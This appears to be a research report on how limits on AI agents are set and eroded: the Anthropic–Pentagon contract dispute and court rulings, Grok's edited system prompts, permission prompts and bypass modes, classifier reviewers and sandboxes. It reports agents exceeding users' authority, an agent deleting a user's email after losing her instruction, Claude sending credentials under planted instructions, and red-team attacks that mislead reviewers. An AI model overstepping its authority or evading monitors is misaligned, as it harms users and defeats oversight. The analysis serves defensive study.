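| What the developer can change after delivery | Nothing, except by training a new model, which the department tests before use | Classifiers and other safeguards |

OpenAI's contract nevertheless allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase that Anthropic had rejected. It forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these required human control in a particular case, the clause would not forbid the use.

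OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published clauses only partly support this. They cite the department's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but they contain no general statement fixing the other laws and policies in their current form.

The surveillance clause became stricter within days, so a contract can evidently change quickly when both parties want it to. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial suppliers, the example Amodei had used. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new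 agreement.

Axios reported the view that the agreement still left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens, and the Center for AI Safety noted that some sceptics thought the amended wording was too vague to prevent such surveillance. Their objection has some merit, because the new text covers "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Anthropic had worried, among other things, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. An agent that did so during a lawful foreign intelligence task might not breach OpenAI's clause.

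OpenAI says its cloud deployment cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device. That may hold for a drone that loses its radio link, but it is less convincing for a system that stays connected and lets a remote model choose the targets. In that case, the protection would come from the classifiers, the staff and the contract.

Amodei was harsher in a memo to employees that later leaked, calling the safety layer "safety theater". He apologised on 5 March for the memo's tone and said that it did not reflect his considered views, so the memo is poor evidence of how the safeguards work. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not receive the supply-chain label and asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company.

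### What the courts decided

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. One law concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Anthropic challenged its use in a federal court in California. The other, passed in 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product's operation. Only the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under it.

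The two courts disagreed from the start. According to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 26 March. On 8 April, however, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtained AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

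In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although the department remained free to choose another supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found no evidence that Anthropic had a back door into a model it had delivered. Anthropic could not view, alter or shut down a deployed model, and the department and cloud providers tested each new version before approving it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

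On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Its opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives weight to the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from performing government users' tasks. Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department could not keep using systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

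The majority treated motive as irrelevant. It read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, so an openly declared safety restriction could count as a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant subversive acts carried out by deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) stresses her warning that the majority's reading would cover any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology industry association, had supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern follows directly from the majority's definitions.

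Under that reasoning, a developer's influence over its own model is a security risk in itself. Architectural limits could therefore be more open to this objection than written ones. Anthropic lost all access to a model after delivering it, while OpenAI hosts its model and can update the classifiers that determine what it will do. The department accepted OpenAI's control by contract, but if the two later disagreed about a blocked task, the department could cite that control as a reason to exclude OpenAI as well.

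On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

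### One refusal and one untested design

Anthropic's refusal shows that a written restriction can survive a very large customer's ultimatum, but not that written restrictions usually do. In the same month, the company weakened its pause commitment through the same kind of document. It may have held firm on the two military uses because its leaders felt more strongly about them, or because the argument had become so public. The size of the loss alone does not explain the difference, since Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

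The evidence is also subject to selection bias. The dispute became visible because Anthropic refused, and a supplier that quietly accepts "any lawful use" leaves no court record. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

The two restrictions were durable but hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

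OpenAI's design looks stronger on that point, but it is unclear whether it will last. OpenAI has full discretion over its safety stack, so it can either refuse or agree to a request to loosen the classifiers. Because the work is classified, outsiders might never learn of a change. OpenAI's contract does not show that its architecture persuaded the department, because OpenAI also accepted the contract language that Hegseth had demanded, and the effects of the two cannot be separated.

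A real test would come if a classifier blocked something the department considered lawful and urgent. A smaller episode from 2025 suggests how a supplier might respond. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to let the agency use the model for its work. That was probably the right decision for a public health agency, and Anthropic made it without being given an ultimatum.

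## System prompts, permission settings and approval requests

One person can change a system prompt or a permission setting, whereas changing a negotiated contract requires the consent of two parties. Many products also let a user permanently waive an approval request with one click. The people who find these limits annoying are often the people who control them, so commercial pressure rarely has to take the form of an ultimatum.

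### Why an instruction is not a barrier

A language model generates its reply in small pieces, selecting each from many possible continuations with different probabilities. A sentence in the system prompt shifts those probabilities. Given an instruction never to delete email, a well-trained model will rarely request a deletion, but the chance is never zero and depends on the rest of its input. A coded check in the scaffolding doesn't vary with these probabilities.

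Software enforces some approval steps, while others depend only on an instruction, according to *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of the instruction packages that agents load for particular jobs. A user who sees an agent pause for approval can't easily tell which kind it is, and a later instruction to proceed without asking may cancel the second kind.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents keep to a user's instructions when nothing else restrains them. The researchers, from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had asked for. For each case, they specified the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions outside the agent's authority. In one example, a user asks an agent to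 diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

The researchers turned the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. They ran each task once for every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of scaffolding, for a total of 6,864 runs. They deliberately left the unauthorised action technically possible. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but didn't volunteer where the limit was. Another model judged each run, and a person checked 100 of the runs and agreed with 97% of the model's verdicts on authority.

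Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and scaffolding. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when they encountered planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing did so in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't consult the user. The gap remained after adjustment for model, scaffolding, effort and subject area, but it may exist because agents ask more often in tasks where the limit is easier to spot.

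Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures, so their 19.2% rate describes situations where agents are prone to overstep, not ordinary work. It doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. The rate may also be too low for those situations, since the judge counted only the unauthorised actions that the researchers had listed in advance. Each limit came from the scope of a request, so agents might break an explicit ban in a system prompt less often.

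Even an obedient model can't apply a rule if it lacks the relevant facts, however sternly the system prompt is worded. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder is a staffing document restricted to managers, but nothing the agent can see marks it as restricted. In 60 cases of this kind, five models each broke company policy between 54 and 59 times. Wu and Gong then built a checker with access to the company's records on people and documents. It classified 93.0% of all runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that looked only at content.

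### The OpenClaw inbox

An agent can also lose an instruction while it is working. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, a personal agent running on her Mac mini. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account. The arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction, the automatic shortening of a long conversation. The shortened version left out her instruction. Screenshots show the agent running commands to clear out old email while Yue sent three messages in three minutes telling it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

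It is unclear how many emails Yue lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists the event as an attempt to delete her emails, but in a post quoted in Fortune (2026), she said the agent was quickly deleting her inbox.

This limit was lost because the instruction was part of a conversation that the software could shorten, like the "don't push" message that Claude Code's classifier can lose. Nobody decided to remove it, and no commercial pressure was involved. Yue's small test didn't reveal the problem because it never got long enough to trigger compaction. A rule in the scaffolding that blocked deletions would have stayed in force.

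### Grok's changing prompt

In 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, made unusually well-documented edits to the system prompt of its Grok chatbot. In February, after Grok named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, someone changed the prompt to shield them. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

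At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, another edit led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a picture of a dog. xAI called the edit unauthorised. Neowin (2025) reported that the person who made it had bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review process and monitor Grok around the clock.

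The prompt caused problems again less than two months later. In June, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI gave a different cause. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that a software update on the night of 7 July had brought back some old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. If xAI was right, a change in the surrounding code altered the instructions without anybody setting out to edit them, and a review of deliberate prompt edits might not have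 caught it.

On 11 July xAI issued new instructions, and on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers. The New York Times tested successive versions on 41 political questions. Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of them by 11 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. They still leaned left on social topics such as abortion, so the prompt influenced the answers strongly but not completely. xAI also sold businesses a version without these edits, which gave much more neutral answers.

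Changing a system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly without a full update, as Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. This speed helped xAI withdraw harmful instructions within about a day. It also let the company reverse a correction within a week, under pressure that came at least as much from its owner as from its customers.

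The edits concerned a chatbot's opinions, not an agent's permissions. But if a system prompt contains a sentence requiring approval before an agent makes a payment, an employee could delete it in the same way. Publishing the prompts helped outsiders follow the changes but did not prevent them. Outsiders don't have that help when a company keeps its agent's prompt private.

### Permission prompts, allow rules and bypass modes

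A permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it, is a firmer limit because the scaffolding enforces it. When the model requests an action, the scaffolding runs it if a rule allows it, refuses if a rule forbids it, and otherwise asks the user. The user can approve the action once or choose an option such as "don't ask again", which adds an allow rule for similar actions. A bypass mode, called Full Access in Codex and trust-all-tools in Amazon's coding agent Kiro, turns off all the prompts.

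Developers began with cautious defaults. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The software reliably waited for an answer, so the protection depended on how carefully users reviewed each request and whether they kept the requests enabled.

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026, the figure had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that, during one week of interactive command-line sessions, Amazon's Kiro requested approval for 15.8% of tool calls and users granted it 97.1% of the time.

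Many users had also turned off some or all approval requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a shell allow rule by hand, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started with trust-all-tools on.

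Many of the handmade rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command for a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, though it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. A Python program can delete files or send data over the network, so permission to run any Python command is close to permission to do anything. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sizable minority of the company's staff who allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One configuration file always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with approvals turned off.

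Approval prompts disappear quickly because each one gives the user another chance to turn it off. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of choosing "don't ask again" each time a certain kind of request appears. The chance that the prompt is still on after 100 requests is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a busy programmer may see that many in a few days. This can happen without customers lobbying the developer or the developer changing its policy.

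Approval prompts can also give users too little information to judge a request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. These reports cover only cases of damage, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

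### What a 97% approval rate means

A high approval rate doesn't prove that human reviewers are careless. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99. OpenAI's automated reviewer also approves about 99% of requests, and OpenAI presents that as a sign that the reviewer doesn't obstruct work.

How people respond to other requests is better evidence of inattention. When Claude Code shows users a plan for a whole task, they reject 39% of plans. People may disagree with plans more often because plans involve matters of taste. But the difference also fits research, summarised in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), showing that people can pay less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure. Researchers would have to show users a dangerous request to find out whether they would notice it.

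Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through an outside vendor. The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study and worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

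The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). Claude Code's classifier, tested on the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Asking a person to approve every action can therefore be less safe than asking less often, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues in general terms. Suppose a tool sends only its riskiest requests to the user and fails to flag one dangerous action in ten. A user who stays as alert as the testers were early on will catch 90% × 17%, or about 15%, of the dangerous actions. If the tool asks about every action instead, the user will catch about 5% after seeing 50 prompts.

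The study is an imperfect guide to real work. The testers had no files of their own to lose and didn't know the project as its owner would, so they had less reason to be careful and less knowledge to draw on. On the other hand, knowing that somebody was watching may have made them more careful. Anthropic also ran the study and had a commercial interest in the result. Even if programmers working on their own code were four times as attentive as the testers, they would have caught only 54% of the commands.

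The study compared the classifier only with the existing style of prompt. It didn't test less frequent or better-explained prompts, or approval of a whole plan, where users already push back far more often.

### How the classifiers work

A classifier can take over the user's part in the permission system. In Claude Code's auto mode, a requested action goes through these steps:

1. The software runs the action if it uses a tool that can't change anything, such as a file search, or if it matches a narrow rule that the user has written. It ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as a rule that permits any Python command.
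2. It also runs ordinary edits to files inside the project, which the user can review afterwards and reverse.
3. It sends everything else to a fast classifier, which answers "block" or "allow" without reasoning. Anthropic instructs this stage to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the fast stage objects, the classifier considers the action again, this time with reasoning. It checks a list of more than twenty kinds of prohibited action, then the exceptions, and then whether the user authorised the action.
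5. If the classifier still objects, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After repeated blocks the software asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool output, where an attacker might have planted instructions, and a separate check scans that output before it reaches the agent. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job by number, the classifier can't distinguish a number found in a real search from one the agent made up.

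With OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews only requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval, went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

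GitHub's assisted permissions for its Copilot agent became generally available on 26 October 2026. *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* (Rojas, 2026) explains that a model reviews requests to run a command, open a web address or reach a location in the file system. Copilot goes ahead with requests that the model considers clearly safe and asks the user about the rest, whereas Claude Code and Codex usually have the agent try something else in doubtful cases.

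Cursor, another coding tool, has a reviewer that can open files before it decides whether to block an action, because the safety of a command that runs a script depends on the script's contents. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

| Product | Actions that go to the reviewing model | What follows an objection | Status |
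|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Those outside the safe list, narrow user rules and project edits | The agent tries another way; the user decides after repeated blocks | Default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026 |
| Codex Auto-review | Requests to act outside the sandbox | The agent tries another way or asks the user | Optional |
| Copilot assisted permissions | Requests for commands, file locations and web addresses | The user decides | Optional |
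| Kiro "Approve for me" | Those that no rule covers | Kiro blocks unsafe actions and asks about unclear ones | Off by default |
| Cursor Auto-review | Those that allow rules and the sandbox do not cover | The agent tries another way; sometimes the user decides | Default for new users |

### From preview to default

Auto mode went from an experiment to the normal way of using Claude Code in about five months. Anthropic released it in March 2026 as an opt-in research preview for customers on its Team plan. The company recommended using it in isolated environments because the classifier might still allow some risky actions.

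On 7 August Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and stopped charging those customers for the classifier's extra computing. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the change took effect on 14 August. Users who had set a different default kept it, and large organisations on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in. On 22 October Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, again for the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators were to receive an email before the change reached their organisations.

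The published evidence doesn't cover the extension to other apps. Anthropic states that the data in its August article are specifically about Claude Code. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but a user can't take back a badly judged email that an agent has sent.

### What the classifiers miss

Anthropic's earlier tests gave a worse result than the 89% in the tester study. The company collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the user's request, and the classifier let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

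In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of overreach in agents themselves.

The 17% and the 89% measure different things. The testers and the classifier faced clearly dangerous commands, while judgements in the 52 cases depended on what the user had authorised. Anthropic also drew those cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so people had noticed every one of these dangers. The set therefore can't show how many dangers people overlook, and it favours human reviewers in any comparison.

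In the earlier tests, the fast stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted missing more dangerous actions in return for far fewer interruptions. That may be a sensible trade, since users who face constant interruptions tend to switch to bypass mode, where nothing checks the agent's actions. It also shows that a developer under commercial pressure can make a classifier more lenient without removing it.

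Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to plant malicious instructions for agents to find. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded against the newest Claude models even in bypass mode, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result. In Codex, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which is better evidence that a reviewer can help.

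OpenAI reports that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. OpenAI's red team also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. They add that it can't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

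### A rollback or a better safeguard

Auto mode meets the definition of a rollback because it switches off a limit by default. Claude Code used to require a person's approval for every shell command, but for most new users it no longer does. The change also had commercial benefits. Anthropic says auto mode makes its newest models more practical to leave running for hours, and that business-plan users who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. Users of rival products also wanted fewer interruptions, and one Kiro customer wrote of being "really tired of approving every single request".

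On this reading, the companies helped cause the failure they later cited as a reason for change, by showing people too many approval requests with too little information. When people stopped reading the requests, the companies had a classifier make the decisions instead. Fewer and clearer requests might have kept users in charge. A user may also know things that aren't in the classifier's input, such as which file the personnel department has restricted. Anthropic wrote that for somebody who approves each action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Making it the default applies it to careful users too, unless they change the setting.

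The argument that auto mode is a better safeguard rests on how little protection manual approval was providing. If a quarter of Claude Code sessions had no permission prompts, and users in the rest caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6%, human approval was stopping only about 10% of dangerous commands. Auto mode also ignores the broad allow rules that many users had written, so it checks commands that manual mode had been letting through. In the tester study, keeping a person as a second check would have added little, because people caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

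Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. A model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

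The evidence supports replacing approval requests for routine programming by people who had stopped reading them, as most users seem to have done. It doesn't support replacing them for changes to critical systems, where Anthropic still recommends that a person review each action. Approval requests were a weak safeguard by the time Anthropic replaced them, so a rollback of this kind can leave users better protected.

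It also changes who can loosen the limit next. Users loosened the old limit by adding rules and clicking "don't ask again", and they could see those choices in their own settings. The classifier is a model following a prompt that Anthropic writes and ships, with a few sections that customers can adapt. Anthropic can therefore edit that prompt, as xAI edited Grok's. Anthropic and OpenAI have at least published miss rates that later versions can be compared with. GitHub has published neither the rules its reviewer applies nor how often it wrongly approves a request, so Copilot's users would struggle to notice if the reviewer became more lenient.

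## Sandboxes, scaffolding code and tool interfaces

Classifiers, which have taken over many approval decisions, estimate whether an action is dangerous and whether the user wanted it. A sandbox restricts the files and network addresses that a program can reach, regardless of those estimates, so it can stop an upload that the model, the classifier and the user have all approved.

### How a sandbox blocks an action

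Suppose an agent runs a command to send a file to an unfamiliar website. The program that carries out the command has to request a network connection from the operating system, which checks the request against the sandbox's rules and returns an error if they don't allow the address. The model may respond to the error by trying a different command, but the operating system applies the same check to every attempt.

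According to Anthropic, the sandbox in Claude Code restricts a command, any script it runs, and any program that script starts. The sandbox sends all network traffic through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that compares each destination with a list of approved domains and prompts the user about new ones.

Limits on an agent's file access and outgoing connections are most useful when a harmful instruction looks legitimate. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included sending the employee's login credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that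 only limits on files and outgoing connections could have prevented the leak.

A sandbox can still fail if its code has a flaw. In Anthropic's experience, mature components that other organisations had hardened over many years held up well, while the failures came from parts Anthropic had written itself. Research proposals have a similar weakness. Eleven of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed define mathematically precise policies, but none comes with a proof that its program enforces them correctly. Michael and Roesner think developers should attempt such proofs, since the enforcement code is a relatively small part of any agent.

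### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main agent products, partly because their users differ in how well they can supervise an agent.

The chat application, claude.ai, can write and run code. It runs the code in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, so the code can't damage the user's computer. But the agent also can't work on the user's own files, and files in the container last only for the session.

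Claude Code needs access to a programmer's computer to be useful. Anthropic first relied on approval requests, reasoning that programmers can read a shell command and judge its effects. When users began approving requests with little attention, Anthropic added a sandbox that uses security features built into macOS and Linux. By default, commands inside this sandbox can read files and change those in the current project, but they can't use the network.

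Claude Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic didn't expect its users to understand shell commands. Cowork therefore runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The code can access the folder that the user has chosen to share and a folder of Claude settings, but nothing else on the user's computer. Login credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Users can share a folder as read-only, with full access, or with permission to change files but not delete them.

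| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Files it can reach | Who can widen its access |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files for the session | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | The user's computer, inside a sandbox if the user or administrator has turned it on | Most files for reading; the current project for writing | The user or the customer's administrator |
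| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders that the user shares | The user, within any limits the administrator sets; Anthropic, by changing the design |

### Fewer interruptions

In Anthropic's internal testing, Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% because actions inside the sandbox no longer needed individual approval. Customers whose work involves more outside services may see a smaller drop.

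A sandbox may also make users less likely to turn off the remaining prompts, because they see fewer of them. In the earlier example, a user had a 1% chance of choosing "don't ask again" at each request, so the prompt had about a 37% chance of still being on after 100 requests. If a sandbox cuts those 100 requests to 16, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%.

A company can therefore have a commercial reason to build a hard boundary. Customers get an agent that works longer without interrupting them, and the developer can offer more autonomy without relying on customers to monitor it. Anthropic writes that a tight perimeter makes it possible to relax oversight, and it supplies a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended. It also says its staff now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access the company would have refused to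 consider a year earlier.

The 84% figure measures interruptions, though, not prevented harm. Customers will value the sandbox only while it doesn't interfere with their work. Anthropic has described sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for each new capability. A programmer whose project needs a blocked service may find it quicker to turn the sandbox off.

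The developer may also have removed other safeguards, such as review of the agent's individual actions, because the sandbox made them unnecessary. Loosening the sandbox later would then be riskier than it would have been at the start.

### Codex gains internet access

OpenAI released the cloud version of Codex on 16 May 2025. Each task ran in its own container, and OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) said that the agent had no internet access while it worked. The container had a connection while it downloaded the user's code and its dependencies, but OpenAI cut it before giving the model control.

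OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), a safety document published on the same day, lists four risks specific to Codex. The lack of a connection helped with three of them:

- A user might ask Codex to do something harmful. Without a connection, it couldn't flood a website with traffic or break into another computer.
- Codex might make a mistake. It couldn't accidentally destroy data in a remote database that it had no way to reach.
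- Codex might follow malicious instructions. It wouldn't encounter any on the web, and if it found some in the user's files, it couldn't send the user's code to an attacker.

The remaining risk, that Codex would falsely claim to have finished a task, had nothing to do with the network.

On 3 June, 18 days after the launch, OpenAI let Codex users turn on internet access for the agent. Developers had been requesting this since the release, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade*. Internet access is useful to them because it lets an agent install missing software and run tests that depend on a remote server. OpenAI left it off by default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "complex tradeoffs" and told people to read about the risks carefully (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*).

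Users could not change the original restriction, so for them it was architectural. It was probably much easier for OpenAI to change, because the containers already had a connection during setup. OpenAI had to keep that connection open and add some controls, rather than build a new network. Customers who judged the limit by how fixed it looked would have overestimated how long it would last.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for Codex's internet access setting, still warns about malicious instructions and leaks of code or passwords. To limit access, customers can list the domains that Codex may contact and block the types of web request that normally send or change data. They can also allow every domain without restriction.

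Customers who don't want to write their own list can select one called "Common dependencies", which contains about 70 domains that programmers often use. OpenAI says it will update this list in response to feedback and as programming tools change. If a customer selects it, OpenAI could therefore give the agent access to new domains without anyone at the customer's company changing a setting.

Later in June, the switch disappeared for some users. Complaints in *Codex missing internet access controls*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, show how quickly people had come to depend on it. One user called internet access "the only reason I use Codex over other solutions", and another wrote that many of their workflows broke. Some could still use the connection in projects they had set up earlier, while others lost it there too. The feature later returned, though it is unclear whether OpenAI had removed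 the switch on purpose.

When OpenAI withheld internet access at launch, customers could complain only about a missing feature. Three weeks after OpenAI added the switch for internet access, the same restriction broke work they were already doing. A limit can therefore be harder to restore than to keep, even for a company that controls all the code.

OpenAI is stricter with its own employees, who can't give Codex open-ended network access (OpenAI, 2026). A central policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. When Codex fetches a web page, it has to use a copy stored by OpenAI. Employees can't override any of these requirements. An administrator at another company could impose similar rules, but would have to decide to do so and then resist requests to relax them.

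### Claude Cowork moves part of the agent outside

The first version of Cowork ran both the agent loop and the agent's code inside a virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the loop onto the user's computer but kept the code that the agent writes and runs in the virtual machine.

Anthropic made the change for reliability. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product became unusable, because the loop ran inside it. With the loop outside, Claude can still respond and help the user fix the error. Anthropic judged that the change had "minimal security impact", since the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach.

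Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, which connect the agent to other software on the same computer, out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there, and updates to the virtual machine could break them. Some couldn't work there at all because they had to communicate with a database or another program on the real computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and leaves administrators to decide which to allow.

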